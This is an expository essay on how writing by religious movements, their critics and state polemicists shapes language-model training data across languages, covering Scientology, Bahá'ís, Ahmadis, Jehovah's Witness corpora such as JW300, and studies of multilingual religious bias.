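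The church also answers its critics directly. After *The New Yorker* published Lawrence Wright's 2011 profile of Paul Haggis, a film director who had left Scientology, the church's magazine *Freedom* attacked the article at length. After the actress Leah Remini began a television series with other former members in 2016, the church put up websites about her and her guests, with statements from relatives and former colleagues. The group Scientologists Taking Action Against Discrimination (STAND) publishes members' replies to journalists whom it accuses of bigotry.

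Some of these replies contain facts the critic left out, but many are about the critic's character, which rarely settles whether a particular accusation is true. By answering each accusation, the church also adds to the text about its disputes, repeating the names and events its opponents write about.

### What is left for a model to learn from

Nobody has published a breakdown of online writing about Scientology by subject, so any judgement about the balance is rough. The 2009 Wikipedia dispute covered more than 400 articles, a large number for a religion with so few members in the census. With that many articles, many could be about individual critics, officials and court cases.

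Critics of Scientology cover lawsuits against the church in great detail. Part of one blog post by Tony Ortega (2023), a journalist who has written about Scientology for decades, covered whether the church had told a woman suing it which two arbitrators had agreed to serve, and whether the judge might set a deadline the next morning. In *A Scientology Committee of Evidence is Not Arbitration*, Mike Rinder argued that "religious arbitration" did not exist in any of Hubbard's policies, and that the church had never held an arbitration before a couple named Garcia sued it. Rinder had once run the church's Office of Special Affairs, so he was well placed to know. Both men are valuable sources on the church's legal tactics, but a reader could follow their blogs for months and learn little about an ordinary auditing session.

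Writers also favour celebrity members such as Tom Cruise, because stories about them interest people who would never read about ordinary Scientologists. The Xenu story is probably the most familiar subject. Much of the writing about it is mockery, but heavy coverage can also produce a good account. In 2009 Mikael Rothstein, a Danish scholar of religion, judged that the "most sober and enlightening" text on the myth was probably Wikipedia's anonymous article.

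Someone who learned about Scientology only from the most repeated material could explain its secret cosmology in detail but not what its members ordinarily do. A newcomer typically practises communication exercises with a partner, studies Hubbard's writings with a dictionary at hand, and answers an auditor's questions while holding two metal cylinders wired to a meter. Many members never reach the third Operating Thetan level, and some may leave without having heard of Xenu from the church. Former members do describe the courses, usually while explaining how they became involved and what later went wrong. The church describes the courses mainly through success stories.

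Scholars have filled some of this gap. The anthropologist Harriet Whitehead, in *Renunciation and Reformulation* (1987), analysed how auditing changes the way people understand their experiences. Donald Westbrook interviewed current members for *Among the Scientologists* (2019), and Aled Thomas studied people who practise auditing outside the church in *Free Zone Scientology* (2021). Hugh Urban's 2011 history draws on government and court records for its account of the church's long fight over its tax status. Neither members nor former members could have supplied these records from memory.

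Like Barker, scholars of Scientology have had to weigh a movement's cooperation against their own independence. For *The Road to Total Freedom* (1976), the sociologist Roy Wallis spoke to members and former members, let the church read his manuscript, and made changes in response. He also printed a reply by a sociologist who was a Scientologist, so readers could at least compare the two views. Most of these scholars' books are still in copyright, so the open web is more likely to contain a review or an abstract than the chapters on daily practice.

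## Why does the record on Bahá'ís and Ahmadis change with the language?

Many opponents of the Bahá'ís and the Ahmadis write in Persian, Urdu or Arabic, while both communities publish heavily in English. A model trained on several languages may therefore have learned about either faith mainly from its supporters in English but mainly from its opponents in those other languages. Scientologists and their critics, by contrast, have argued mostly in English, so anyone who reads English can find both sides.

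Suppose a user asks whether Bahá'ís have links to Israel. The religion's world headquarters is in Haifa, and Bahá'ís explain that it is there because the Ottoman authorities banished Bahá'u'lláh to nearby Acre in 1868, eighty years before Israel existed. Iranian state media portray Bahá'ís as Israeli spies. Someone searching in English will probably find the Bahá'í explanation first, while someone reading the Iranian press will see the spying accusation.

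### The official library in English

Bahá'u'lláh wrote in Persian and Arabic. Shoghi Effendi, who led the religion from 1921 to 1957, translated many of its scriptures into English, which has been a main language of Bahá'í publishing since then. The online Bahá'í Reference Library offers scriptures and official letters for download. A letter there from the Universal House of Justice (1991) carries a notice that readers may use its content, subject to the site's terms. Developers can easily collect clean text of this kind, though few disclose whether they have.

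The religion's leaders also check much of what members publish. A 1971 memorandum, quoted in a letter from the Universal House of Justice (1998), requires Bahá'ís to get approval for works about the faith before offering them to any publisher, Bahá'í or not. The rule covers pamphlets, translations, poems, songs and film scripts. Reviewers, usually two or three knowledgeable members, check quotations and look for misstatements of the teachings, but they are not supposed to judge literary merit.

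One Bahá'í academic objected that the policy conflicted with free inquiry. The Universal House of Justice (1991) replied that 'Abdu'l-Bahá, Bahá'u'lláh's son and successor, had introduced review as a temporary measure, and that a young, persecuted religion still needed to make sure published accounts of it were correct. It denied that this was censorship, but admitted that review was often "irksome" and frequently took far too long. Slides from the Wilmette Institute (2022), a Bahá'í educational body in the United States, still described review as a "temporary necessity".

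Juan Cole, a historian who left the religion, called review "in-house censorship" in 1998. In the late 1970s, reviewers had rejected a manuscript by another historian, Denis MacEoin, who resigned from the faith and later published the material with an academic press. The Bahá'í scholar Moojan Momen replied to MacEoin that review at the journal *Baha'i Studies Review* involved no more censorship than at any other academic journal. The sociologist Margit Warburg thought the policy did not generally hinder serious research, but she also described how the House of Justice had asked a publisher to cut passages from the memoirs of Bahá'u'lláh's barber. If she is right, the policy affects accounts of the founders much more than other work, such as a history of the Bahá'ís of Denmark.

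Bahá'ís have more freedom when they write informally online. The Bahá'í Internet Agency's *The Internet and Literature Review* (2011) exempts personal pages, blogs and social media from review, but not electronic books or online journals with an institutional sponsor. Bahá'ís' blogs therefore probably contain more disagreement than their books. Outsiders and former members need no permission, so the sharpest English criticism tends to come from them. Cole and MacEoin are former members, but they write footnoted history, which is very different from a post on r/exmormon.

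### Iranian polemic in Persian

Bahá'í organisations have produced most of the figures on hostile text in Iran. The religion's United Nations office surveyed Iranian media from 17 December 2009 to 16 May 2011 for the Bahá'í International Community's *Inciting Hatred* (2011). The office collected 367 articles and found 58 seminars and conferences, five official exhibitions, several television and radio series, and at least two websites devoted entirely to opposing the faith. It described its collection as a sample. It also reported that the semi-official newspaper *Kayhan* published more than 200 misleading articles about Bahá'ís between 2005 and 2008.

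Writers in this material repeatedly accuse Bahá'ís of being enemies of Islam, of belonging to a "misguided sect" with ties to Satanism, of spying for Israel and the West, and of sexual immorality. One website alleged in January 2011 that Bahá'ís in Tehran gathered on Shia holy days to pray and then took off their clothes to celebrate. Some accusations are hard to reconcile with one another. Iran's intelligence minister claimed that Bahá'ís had joined forces with the Hojjatieh Society, a group founded in the 1950s to oppose them.

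A single speech can generate a lot of text. On 19 October 2010 Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's Supreme Leader, listed the promotion of the Bahá'í Faith among the tactics of Islam's enemies. State television broadcast the speech and the official news agency reported it. Four days later another agency interviewed a cleric, who said that Britain and Russia had created the sect. The next day a military commander blamed Bahá'ís, among many others, for the unrest after the 2009 election, and the intelligence minister made a similar charge on 27 October. These reports all go back to one speech, but software that removes duplicate pages from a training corpus would probably keep most of them because their wording differs.

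The story about Russia is older than the Islamic Republic. In the 1940s, the supposed memoirs of Prince Dolgorukov, a nineteenth-century Russian envoy, circulated in Iran and described how he had invented the Bahá'í religion. Historians regard the text as a forgery. Like Maria Monk's book about the Montreal convent, it was persuasive because it posed as a first-hand confession.

More recent confessions come from real Bahá'ís in custody. The Bahá'í International Community's *Current situation* reports that on 1 February 2026 state television broadcast statements by two Bahá'ís about the previous month's protests, and it calls the statements plainly coerced. It also reports that interrogators gave another detainee, Borna Naimi, electric shocks and handed him a prewritten confession. In a training corpus, a transcript of such a confession would look like an insider's testimony, but it deserves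 even less trust than the statement Linda Epstein signed for her deprogrammers.

Counts of hostile items about Bahá'ís have risen steeply. In a report covered by AP, the Bahá'í International Community counted more than 20,000 in Iranian media under President Hassan Rouhani, who took office in August 2013. The Bahá'í Community of Canada's *The Situation of Bahá'ís in Iran* counts more than 33,000 from 2017 to about the spring of 2021, or over 600 a month. By 2026 the Bahá'í International Community was reporting hundreds of thousands a year, most of them from state-sponsored outlets and accounts.

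That would be at least 25 times the Canadian rate. Some of the growth is probably real, since the Bahá'í World News Service's *This must stop* already described a coordinated network of hundreds of websites and social media accounts in 2021. But the total also depends on whether the count includes reposts and short comments, and the Bahá'í International Community does not explain how it reached the latest figure. The numbers therefore cannot be used to measure how fast the campaign has grown.

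Other organisations repeat these numbers. The International Institute for Religious Freedom cites the 33,000 items but credits the Canadian Bahá'ís, so this is not a second count. Human Rights Watch's *Iran weaponizing justice system to persecute Bahais* (2025) also describes hate propaganda and disinformation. It carries weight because Human Rights Watch is not a Bahá'í body, although it issued the statement jointly with another organisation. There is little reason to doubt that the campaign exists, since senior officials have made many of the accusations in public under their own names, but the only figures for its volume come from the people it targets.

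If the 33,000 items averaged 500 words, which is a guess, they would total 16.5 million words, little more than half of what r/exmormon users may write in comments in a year. But Persian makes up less than 1 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, while English makes up over 40 per cent. The same number of words is therefore a much larger share of the Persian text available for training than of the English text.

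Persian also has text that is friendly to Bahá'ís. The Bahá'í Reference Library includes Persian originals, and Persian-language broadcasters abroad report on the persecution. The Bahá'í Community of Canada points out that Bahá'ís inside Iran have no right of reply. It also describes online libraries with hundreds of anti-Bahá'í books that claim to be objective research, which anyone sorting a Persian corpus by source could easily file under scholarship. Iranian media coverage of Bahá'ís is clearly polemical, but nobody has measured the balance of friendly and hostile text across the whole Persian web.

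### Ahmadi books and their refutations

Sources on Ahmadiyya divide less clearly by language. Mirza Ghulam Ahmad wrote more than eighty books, most of them in Urdu and some in Arabic or Persian, so the community's central texts are in the same languages as many of the attacks on it. Ahmadis have published in English since 1902, when Ahmad founded the magazine *The Review of Religions*. Their leader, the caliph, moved to England in 1984 after Pakistan outlawed much of their religious life. From there the community publishes translations of the Quran in dozens of languages and runs an international television network.

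Muslim scholars began refuting Ghulam Ahmad in Urdu during his lifetime. In 1953, during anti-Ahmadi riots in the Punjab, the Islamist writer Abul A'la Maududi published *The Qadiani Problem*, in which he demanded that the state classify Ahmadis as non-Muslims. A court of inquiry under Justice Muhammad Munir reported in 1954 that the provincial government had subsidised newspapers that stirred up the agitation. It also found that no two of the religious scholars it questioned agreed on what makes a person a Muslim. The judges wrote their report, the most searching official account of the Urdu press campaign, in English, which many of the newspapers' readers did not know.

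South Asian writers took the argument against Ahmadiyya into Arabic. The Indian scholar Abul Hasan Ali Nadwi and the Pakistani cleric Ehsan Elahi Zaheer each wrote an Arabic book against the movement, and Zaheer also wrote Arabic books against the Bahá'ís. Few Arabs have Ahmadi neighbours, so many probably first heard of the movement from its opponents. The Ahmadi community answers them with its own Arabic books, website and television channel.

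Much of the polemic against Ahmadis is also available in English, because Muslim organisations translate religious rulings against them and post them online. An English-speaking reader is therefore more likely to come across hostile religious writing about Ahmadis than about Bahá'ís. The name a user chooses may matter as much as the language. Opponents generally write "Qadiani", so a user who asks about "Qadianis", in English or Urdu, is using the opponents' term.

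### Pakistan's demands to Google and Wikipedia

Pakistani law restricts one side of this argument. The 1984 ordinance bans Ahmadis from preaching their faith, with a penalty of up to three years in prison, while their opponents are free to publish refutations. A 2016 cybercrime law also allows the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority to block or remove online content on several grounds, including "the glory of Islam".

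On 25 December 2020 the regulator announced that it had sent notices to Google and Wikipedia. It complained that searches for the present caliph of Islam produced misleading results, that Google's app store carried an Ahmadi edition of the Quran, and that Wikipedia articles presented the Ahmadi leader, Mirza Masroor Ahmad, as a Muslim. Around the same time, it ordered the American Ahmadis who run the website trueislam.com to take it down and threatened them with a large fine.

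A company can comply with such a demand by hiding a result or an app in one country only, but Wikipedia's volunteers do not make a separate version for Pakistan. In February 2023 the regulator blocked the whole site over what it called sacrilegious content, and the prime minister had it restored within days. The regulator did not publicly identify the articles, so it is unclear whether any were about Ahmadis.

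A web crawler in the United States can still reach pages that Pakistan has blocked, so these demands probably remove little from the training data of American models. The law is likely to have a greater effect on what people write. An Ahmadi in Lahore who explains the faith on a blog risks arrest, while people who write against it do not face that risk. Much of the Urdu text defending Ahmadiyya therefore comes from the community's institutions and from members abroad, and ordinary Ahmadis in Pakistan are probably underrepresented.

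### The caliph's advice on AI

In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for *The Review of Religions*, Carmichael describes a meeting between Mirza Masroor Ahmad and the team behind the Ahmadi community's website. When someone asked about using AI to prepare training material, Ahmad replied that if a person sets out to describe the good and bad sides of something, AI "may unduly emphasise the negative aspects". He added that somebody hearing about the faith, or even an Ahmadi, might not be able to tell what was correct. He advised that the community's experts and scholars should check all relevant output.

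He was speaking about AI output in general, and the article contains no example of a biased answer about Ahmadis. His worry is reasonable, given how much hostile text exists, but it doesn't show that models have this bias. His remedy is also limited, because Ahmadi scholars would quickly notice a false statement about Ghulam Ahmad's claims but would have less reason to notice that a fair criticism was missing.

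The Ahmadi community has also built its own tools. Al Islam's *God, Man, and Machine* describes AI-assisted searching of the Quran and Ghulam Ahmad's collected works, with safeguards meant to stop the system from giving religious answers without a source. The system directs users to official Ahmadi literature instead. Like users of the Adventist system AdventAI, they will mostly see the faith as its own writers present it.

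### Tests in more than one language

Nobody appears to have published a test of how a model answers the same questions about Bahá'ís or Ahmadis in English and in Persian, Urdu or Arabic, though two studies from 2025 come fairly close.

*Out of Sight Out of Mind* (Elsafoury and Hartmann, 2025) examined 23 language models for offensive stereotypes of 270 marginalised groups in English, German, standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic. Some of the models were masked language models, an older type that fills in missing words. Elsafoury and Hartmann gave these models pairs of sentences about each group, one insulting and one not. A group's score was the fraction of pairs in which the model rated the insulting sentence as more probable.

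Elsafoury and Hartmann included "Ahmadi" among the names they tested in Arabic, and it received a particularly low score. They suggest that the models may have no associations with the word, because Arabic news sites, which supplied part of the training text, rarely mention Ahmadis under press restrictions. They therefore do not conclude from the score that the models are fair to Ahmadis.

That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. "Ahmadi" is also a common surname and the name of an oil town in Kuwait, so the models may have learned the word from pages unrelated to religion. Arabic polemicists usually write "Qadiani", so a test of "Ahmadi" could miss what the models learned from them. Researchers could check by running the same sentences with "Qadiani" and with an invented group name. If the invented name scored as low as "Ahmadi", the case that the models know little about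 Ahmadis would be much stronger.

The scores are also an uncertain guide to prejudice. "Sunni", the majority group in most Arab countries, was among the religious names with the highest scores. Elsafoury and Hartmann attribute this to negative stereotypes in Western news translated into Arabic. A group that often appears in reports of violence may have a high score even where most people belong to it.

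Comparing scores between languages is harder still. In a separate test, the researchers asked models that generate text to finish sentences about each group, then counted the completions containing a word from a list of hurtful terms. The model Bloom scored about 27 per cent in English and 11 per cent in standard Arabic. But the English list has 3,360 entries and the Arabic list only 1,147, some of which are English words, so an Arabic insult could easily go uncounted. The researchers reported no separate result for Bahá'ís and did not test Persian or Urdu.

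The other study tests the effect of language more directly but is less relevant to Bahá'ís and Ahmadis. In *Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?*, Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) compiled BRAND, a collection of 2,417 rules from Islam, Hinduism, Christianity and Buddhism, in Bengali and English. In one test, five models had to identify which religion a rule belonged to. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, identified 76 per cent of the specifically Buddhist rules in English but only 48 per cent in Bengali. For Islamic rules, it identified 96 per cent in English and 99 per cent in Bengali.

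Another test used rules that several religions share, so the correct answer was "general". In Bengali, Google's small model Gemma 3 4B wrongly tied about 12 per cent of these rules to one religion, and it chose Islam in 89 per cent of those errors. In English it wrongly tied about 36 per cent to one religion, and it chose Christianity in 72 per cent of those errors. The model's default religion therefore differed by language, as one would expect if it had learned from Bengali text mostly about Islam and English text mostly about Christianity.

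Some of the other results rest on very few errors. Hossain and colleagues count Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash among the models biased towards Islam in Bengali because it chose Islam in 57 per cent of its mistakes. But it classified 99.1 per cent of the 777 shared rules correctly, so it made about seven mistakes and chose Islam in about four of them. Two specialists in religion checked every entry in the collection, but ChatGPT and DeepSeek wrote roughly 70 per cent of the rules, so models may recognise other models' typical descriptions of a religion more easily than the way its followers talk about it.

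Hossain and colleagues also describe earlier work in which Demidova and others had models argue for different religions. Christianity usually won in English and Russian, and Islam did better in Arabic. These studies support the idea that a model's treatment of religion can change with the language. But they all concern large religions, and they test which religion a model chooses by default or picks as the winner of a debate, not whether it repeats false accusations.

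A model may give similar answers in different languages even when the training text differs. Models carry knowledge from one language to another, and Hossain and colleagues cite research suggesting that multilingual models do much of their reasoning in a form shaped by English. A model asked in Persian about Bahá'ís and Israel might therefore give an answer it learned from English sources. In later training, developers may also teach it to treat accusations of spying cautiously in any language.

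### How to settle the matter

A direct test would use one set of questions about each faith, such as who founded it, what its members believe, why governments restrict it and whether a particular accusation is true. Native speakers would translate the questions into English, Persian, Arabic and Urdu, and other translators would translate them back into English to catch changes in meaning. The researchers would ask each question many times with web search off, then again with it on, because a search in Persian may bring up Iranian state media. For Ahmadis, they would ask every question once with "Ahmadi" and once with "Qadiani".

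Translators would then put all the answers into one language so that the markers could not tell the original language of each. The markers would count factual errors, accusations stated as fact, and important omissions, including omitted criticisms. An English answer that omitted the all-male membership of the Universal House of Justice would lose marks, as would a Persian answer that called Bahá'ís spies.

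Models often do worse in languages with less training text, so the test also needs a comparison group. Zoroastrians would work for Persian because they are a small religious minority that the Iranian state recognises. Suppose a model states an unsupported accusation in 12 of 100 Persian answers about Bahá'ís and 2 of 100 English ones, while the figures for Zoroastrians are 3 and 2. The gap is ten points for Bahá'ís and one for Zoroastrians, so general weakness in Persian would explain only a small part of the Bahá'í gap. Ismailis, a Shia minority whom Pakistan still counts as Muslims, could be the comparison group for Ahmadis in Urdu.

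To trace a gap between languages to the training text, the researchers would need a model whose developers had published its corpus. They could then measure the mix of sources in each language and check whether the accusations in the model's answers matched those in the text. They should also test the model before and after post-training. If the Persian answers were hostile before it and fair afterwards, the developers would have corrected a bias that remained in the text.

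## Why do Jehovah's Witness and missionary texts fill small-language corpora?

Persian and Urdu have far more text online than most languages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2*, a dataset for training language models, from almost a hundred snapshots of the public web. It contains about 59 million documents in Persian and nearly 5 million in Urdu, but a thousand or fewer for about three-quarters of the languages it covers, counting each script separately.

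Researchers call a language with little digital text "low-resource". Bible translators, missionaries and Jehovah's Witnesses often wrote much of that text, while their critics and former members have probably written little or nothing. A model's training data in such a language may therefore contain a religion's own writing and hardly any other kind.

### Why evangelists translate

A missionary society may spend years translating texts for 5,000 speakers, too few to support a profitable newspaper, because it hopes to convert them. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) adds a doctrinal reason. Protestants believe that people should hear scripture in their own language, and the Church of England wrote a similar rule for worship into its Articles of Religion in the sixteenth century. Muslims also seek converts, but many regard only the Arabic text as the Quran itself and treat translations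 as explanations of it.

By Hutchinson's figures, the Bible exists in more than 2,000 languages. In *The eBible Corpus* (2023), Åkerman, Baines and colleagues report that translators are working in more than 3,000. Several of these researchers belong to SIL International, an American Bible translation organisation.

Jehovah's Witnesses translate magazines as well as scripture, mostly from English. PIJIP, a law programme at American University in Washington, describes the Witnesses' online material in African languages as particularly rich. By contrast, it notes that Ndebele, an official language of South Africa, had no Wikipedia page.

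These translations are especially useful because researchers can match them with one another. A parallel corpus is a collection of texts in two or more languages in which each sentence or passage sits beside its translation. Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025), in *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, give an example from *The Watchtower* in Kiriol, the Portuguese-based creole of Guinea-Bissau:

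- Kiriol: *Bardadi di Biblia i suma un speliu.*
- Portuguese: *A verdade da Bíblia é como um espelho.*
- English: *Bible truth is like a mirror.*

Someone who knows Portuguese can guess that *speliu* means "mirror", and a program can work it out by counting. If *speliu* often appears in Kiriol sentences whose English translations contain "mirror", and rarely elsewhere, the two words probably mean the same thing. The sentence also adds another case of "truth" next to "Bible", and a model learns that association along with the vocabulary.

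Bibles are easy to align because their verses are already numbered. A 1999 Bible corpus covered 13 languages, and a 2015 corpus covered 100. In 2020 researchers described a collection in more than 1,600 languages but did not release it. Åkerman and colleagues then released 1,009 full or partial translations in 833 languages, about a quarter of them in languages spoken mainly in Papua New Guinea. Each file has 41,899 lines, one for every verse, so a given line number corresponds to the same verse in every file.

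### JW300

The largest collection of Witness text is JW300, which Agić and Vulić (2019) made by copying every publication on jw.org, the Witnesses' official website. Most of the text came from two magazines, *The Watchtower* and *Awake!*. The corpus has 1,335,376 articles in 343 languages, with about 109 million sentences and 1.48 billion words and punctuation marks.

The website gives every translation of an article the same identifying number, so Agić and Vulić could match articles without reading them. They removed the formatting and split the text into sentences. Their software had no rules for the languages of about 40 per cent of the articles, so they used the rules for similar languages. A program called Yasa then paired the sentences within each pair of articles. Such programs typically compare sentence lengths and look for names, numbers and similar words that appear in both sentences.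 This produced an average of about 92,000 aligned sentences for each of 54,376 language pairs.

JW300 is much less important for large languages. OPUS, a big public collection of parallel texts, had over 100 million aligned sentences between English and German, compared with 2.1 million in JW300. Between Afrikaans and Croatian, OPUS had 300,000 and JW300 had 990,000. The OPUS sentences for that pair all came from translations of the Linux operating system's menus and messages, which would not teach a model how to describe everyday life.

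Agić and Vulić tested whether the corpus could help software learn grammar. They used existing software to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in languages where it worked well, then copied the labels to the matching words in another language. Software trained on the results labelled an average of 80.8 per cent of words correctly across 17 languages. The same general approach with Bible text had reached 73.4 per cent. But most of the 17 were well-documented European languages, because a test needs correct answers to check against. The test therefore still relied partly on large languages as stand-ins for small ones, a practice Agić and Vulić criticise.

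Agić and Vulić named bias as the crucial drawback of JW300, and asked whether training on it might spread "the attitude of jw.org towards gender differences". They also argued that the bias was fairly well defined, which could make the corpus useful to people who study bias. On their conference poster, they asked, "What should we (not) learn from this dataset?" According to Hutchinson, more than 180 publications had cited the corpus by March 2024.

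### Masakhane's request

Masakhane is a network of African technologists who build language software for the continent's more than 2,000 languages. Its members used JW300 to train translation models, according to Teresa Hackett of the library organisation EIFL. Young developers could pick a language, take its sentences from the corpus and start work.

As the project grew, Masakhane asked the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) in Nairobi for legal advice. CIPIT found a copyright notice on the Witnesses' website that expressly forbade text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of text. It asked the Witnesses' organisation for permission on Masakhane's behalf, but the organisation refused. Kathleen Siminyu, a Masakhane researcher, said that they had shown how much good the work had done and that the answer was still "a blatant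 no". Hackett does not report why the organisation refused.

Agić and Vulić had told users that the website's terms closely resembled a standard licence for non-commercial use. They may have misread the terms, or the organisation may have changed them later. Whether the ban was binding also depended on the country. Melissa Omino of CIPIT explained that a researcher in the United States might reasonably rely on fair use. Kenya has a narrower exception, and Ghana has none of this kind. An American company could therefore have a better legal claim to use Witness text in Twi than a Twi speaker in Ghana.

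Hutchinson dates the legal advice to 2023, but *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022) already described JW300 as unavailable. In *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (2022), Lignos, Holley and colleagues wrote that JW300's distributors had taken it down after a copyright complaint, until they could get formal permission. The later date may come from the January 2023 conference where Siminyu and Omino told the story.

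Masakhane's models still exist, but the network no longer uses the JW300 corpus. According to CIPIT's *AI for Good Case 1*, the network turned to text that its own community generates. CIPIT describes JW300 as mainly biblical translations, and Hackett calls its sources biblical texts, but most of them are magazine articles. The magazines have published many articles on why Witnesses refuse blood transfusions or do not celebrate birthdays, so a model could learn explanations from them that a Bible translation does not contain.

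### What remains in the general web

Even without JW300, pages from jw.org can reach a model through a general copy of the web, such as Common Crawl. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023), in *MADLAD-400*, sorted Common Crawl text into 498 languages. Two of these Google researchers then inspected 20 documents in each language. They noted significant amounts of Bible text in 141 languages (28 per cent), Jehovah's Witness text in 37, and Latter-day Saint text in two.

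These counts are rough. Kudugunta and colleagues did not define "significant", and the two inspectors did not speak most of the languages. They could often recognize religious text by its web address, but they may have missed religious articles on ordinary-looking sites. They were also checking a preliminary version, from which they later dropped 79 languages because the text was too poor or too scarce.

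Hutchinson points out that the audit reported no significant amounts of Quran text, though there may have been some. Kudugunta and colleagues did find Quran translations in a separate collection that they used to train translation models. They had tried to clean this collection with lists of offensive words in each language. The lists contained words such as "kafir" (unbeliever), "mercy" and "purity", which are common in the Quran, and the researchers found the filter unusable in most languages. A developer who applied such a filter without checking could remove much of a religion's scripture.

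For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues identified which of the top web domains for text in small languages were devoted to the Bible or belonged to Wikipedia and its sister projects. These domains supplied more than half the documents in 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script, or about 70 per cent. Bible sites accounted for most of this.

Penedo and colleagues' list of about forty Bible domains includes jw.org and churchofjesuschrist.org, the Latter-day Saints' website. A *Watchtower* article about anxiety or a sermon by a Latter-day Saint apostle would count as Bible content. The total does not separate scripture, which most Christians share, from the teaching of one church. The corpus is public, so another researcher could count the two churches' pages separately.

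Some of the concentration may come from the software that sorts text by language. Developers train it on examples of each language, and for a small language the only clean examples are often Bible translations. The software may then be better at recognising other biblical text than a football report or a joke. Penedo and colleagues name this as one cause, alongside the shortage of other text. If they are right, some secular writing exists online but never reaches the corpus.

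The 70 per cent is a share of languages, not of text. FineWeb2 contains about 699 million documents in Russian alone, while hundreds of its languages have no more than a hundred documents each. The small languages would be a tiny part of the training data for a model trained on the whole corpus, but religious text may be nearly all of the training data for a model built specifically for one of them.

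### Adam, Satan and a sick grandfather

Twi is the most widely spoken language of Ghana. In *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi*, Azunre, Osei and colleagues (2021) took a model trained on more than a hundred languages, none of them Ghanaian, and trained it further on the Twi part of JW300. They then had it predict the missing word in a sentence meaning "This presented a difficult problem for ___". The five most probable predictions were "me", "Adam", "him", "the house" and "Satan".

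Azunre and colleagues called this a strong religious bias and warned people to use the model with care. Lignos and colleagues cite the example as evidence that a model trained on JW300 "frequently" produces biblical names. That goes too far, because Azunre and colleagues printed the answers for only two sentences, and one of them, about somebody's father, produced no biblical names. Still, the model ranked Satan among the five likeliest people to have a difficult problem, which seems very unlikely for a model trained on Ghanaian newspapers.

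Rowe and colleagues measured the effect on translation more systematically. They trained models from scratch to translate between Kiriol and both English and Portuguese. Their main sources were almost 30,000 Bible verses and nearly 7,000 paragraphs from *The Watchtower*. They tested the models on 1,000 everyday sentences from a dictionary, such as "My grandfather suffered a heart attack."

Rowe and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which compares short runs of words in a machine translation with those in a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models trained on both religious sources averaged 4.23 on the dictionary sentences, which is very poor. According to the paper's appendix, the same models averaged about 21 on Bible verses they had not seen in training and about 8 on unseen *Watchtower* paragraphs. The table gives averages across the four translation directions.

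| Text used to train the models | Average BLEU on dictionary sentences |
|---|---|
| Bible only | 3.7 |
| Bible and *Watchtower* | 4.2 |
| The same, plus 300 other dictionary sentences | 8.2 |
| The same, plus 600 dictionary sentences | 9.7 |
| The same, with the 600 sentences repeated five times | 10.9 |
| All of these, plus a word list and Witness articles about donations | 11.9 |

Adding *The Watchtower* to the Bible raised the score very little, although its language is less formal and its articles also cover money, transport and technology. Even that small gain is uncertain, because scores varied a good deal between repeated runs. Just 300 dictionary sentences nearly doubled the score.

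A native speaker saw little of this improvement, and gave samples from the models with and without the 600 extra sentences nearly the same marks for accuracy and fluency. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both sets of translations were too poor for a person to notice a difference. The extra sentences also came from the same dictionary as the test, so the models may have learned its short, simple style without becoming much better at Kiriol in general.

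### Does the doctrine come with the vocabulary?

The Twi and Kiriol experiments provide good evidence that religious training text affects which words a model predicts and what it can translate. Neither experiment tested whether a model favours the doctrine of the people who wrote the text. Adam and Satan are figures in Jewish, Christian and Muslim tradition, so the Twi answers are not specific to the Witnesses. A model can also rate "Satan" as a likely next word without being more likely to state that Satan exists.

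To test whether models pick up Witness doctrine, researchers would need statements on which Witnesses disagree with other Christians. These could cover the Trinity, blood transfusions and death, since Witnesses believe that the dead are unconscious. They could write 100 pairs of Twi sentences, with one sentence in each pair agreeing with the Witnesses and the other with most Ghanaian Christians. They would then compare three models trained on equal amounts of text, one on JW300, one on the Bible and one on secular sources.

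If the JW300 model rated the Witness sentence as more probable in 70 pairs, the Bible model in 45 and the secular model in 50, the Witness articles would seem to have raised the probability the model assigns to Witness doctrine. If the Bible model also scored 70, the cause would more likely be biblical language in general. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Some vocabulary reflects doctrine. Witnesses believe that Jesus died on an upright stake, and their English Bible has "torture stake" where most others have "cross". If their Twi publications make the same choice, a translation model trained on them might use "stake" for "cross" when translating a Catholic hymn. Pronouns may be another case, and they offer a practical way to examine the worry about gender. Twi uses the same word for "he" and "she", so a model translating into English has to choose between them, and the elders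 in Witness articles are always men. But secular text also tends to describe leaders as men, so this test too would need a comparison model.

The effect on a large chatbot is harder to predict. JW300 has up to 2.5 million sentences in languages such as English, far more than in most small languages. Yet models can still give negative answers about Jehovah's Witnesses in English, where critics and former members also write a great deal. There is probably much less criticism in Twi. But as with Persian, a chatbot asked in Twi whether Witnesses shun former members could repeat facts and accusations from English sources, perhaps in wording like that of *The Watchtower*.

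### Should developers use it anyway?

*Multilingual Open Text Release 1* lists the Bible's disadvantages as training text: it covers a narrow range of subjects, often in old-fashioned language, and reflects a religious point of view. But the alternatives can be worse. Lignos and colleagues examined Wikidata, a public database that many people use as a source of names in small languages. Of its 25,222 labels in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of the Canadian Arctic, only 429 used the official Inuktitut script, and 97 per cent were identical to the English labels. A *Watchtower* article at least consists of sentences written by someone who knows the language.

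Witness text has also produced useful results. Azunre and colleagues compared a simple word model's similarity scores for Twi words with people's ratings. The model, trained on JW300 alone, achieved a correlation of 0.42, against 0.39 for an earlier model of the same type trained on the Bible and Wikipedia. They defended their Twi models as the best they could do at the time. To reduce the bias, they had also put together 25,421 new English-Twi sentence pairs for further training. The Kiriol scores suggest that even a few hundred such sentences might help, at least for text that resembles them.

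Hutchinson, who works at Google, complains that researchers treat religious text as mere data, but does not tell them to stop using it. Thousands of papers in the main archive of language-technology research mention the Bible, but very few discuss the ethics of using it. Hutchinson asks whether the right people helped make a translation, whether they were paid fairly, and whether those who recorded readings of scripture agreed to have their voices used this way. The last question arises because one well-known project trained speech software for over a thousand languages on New Testament readings and missionary recordings. Hutchinson also asks where the money goes if a developer buys such material from an organisation that seeks converts.

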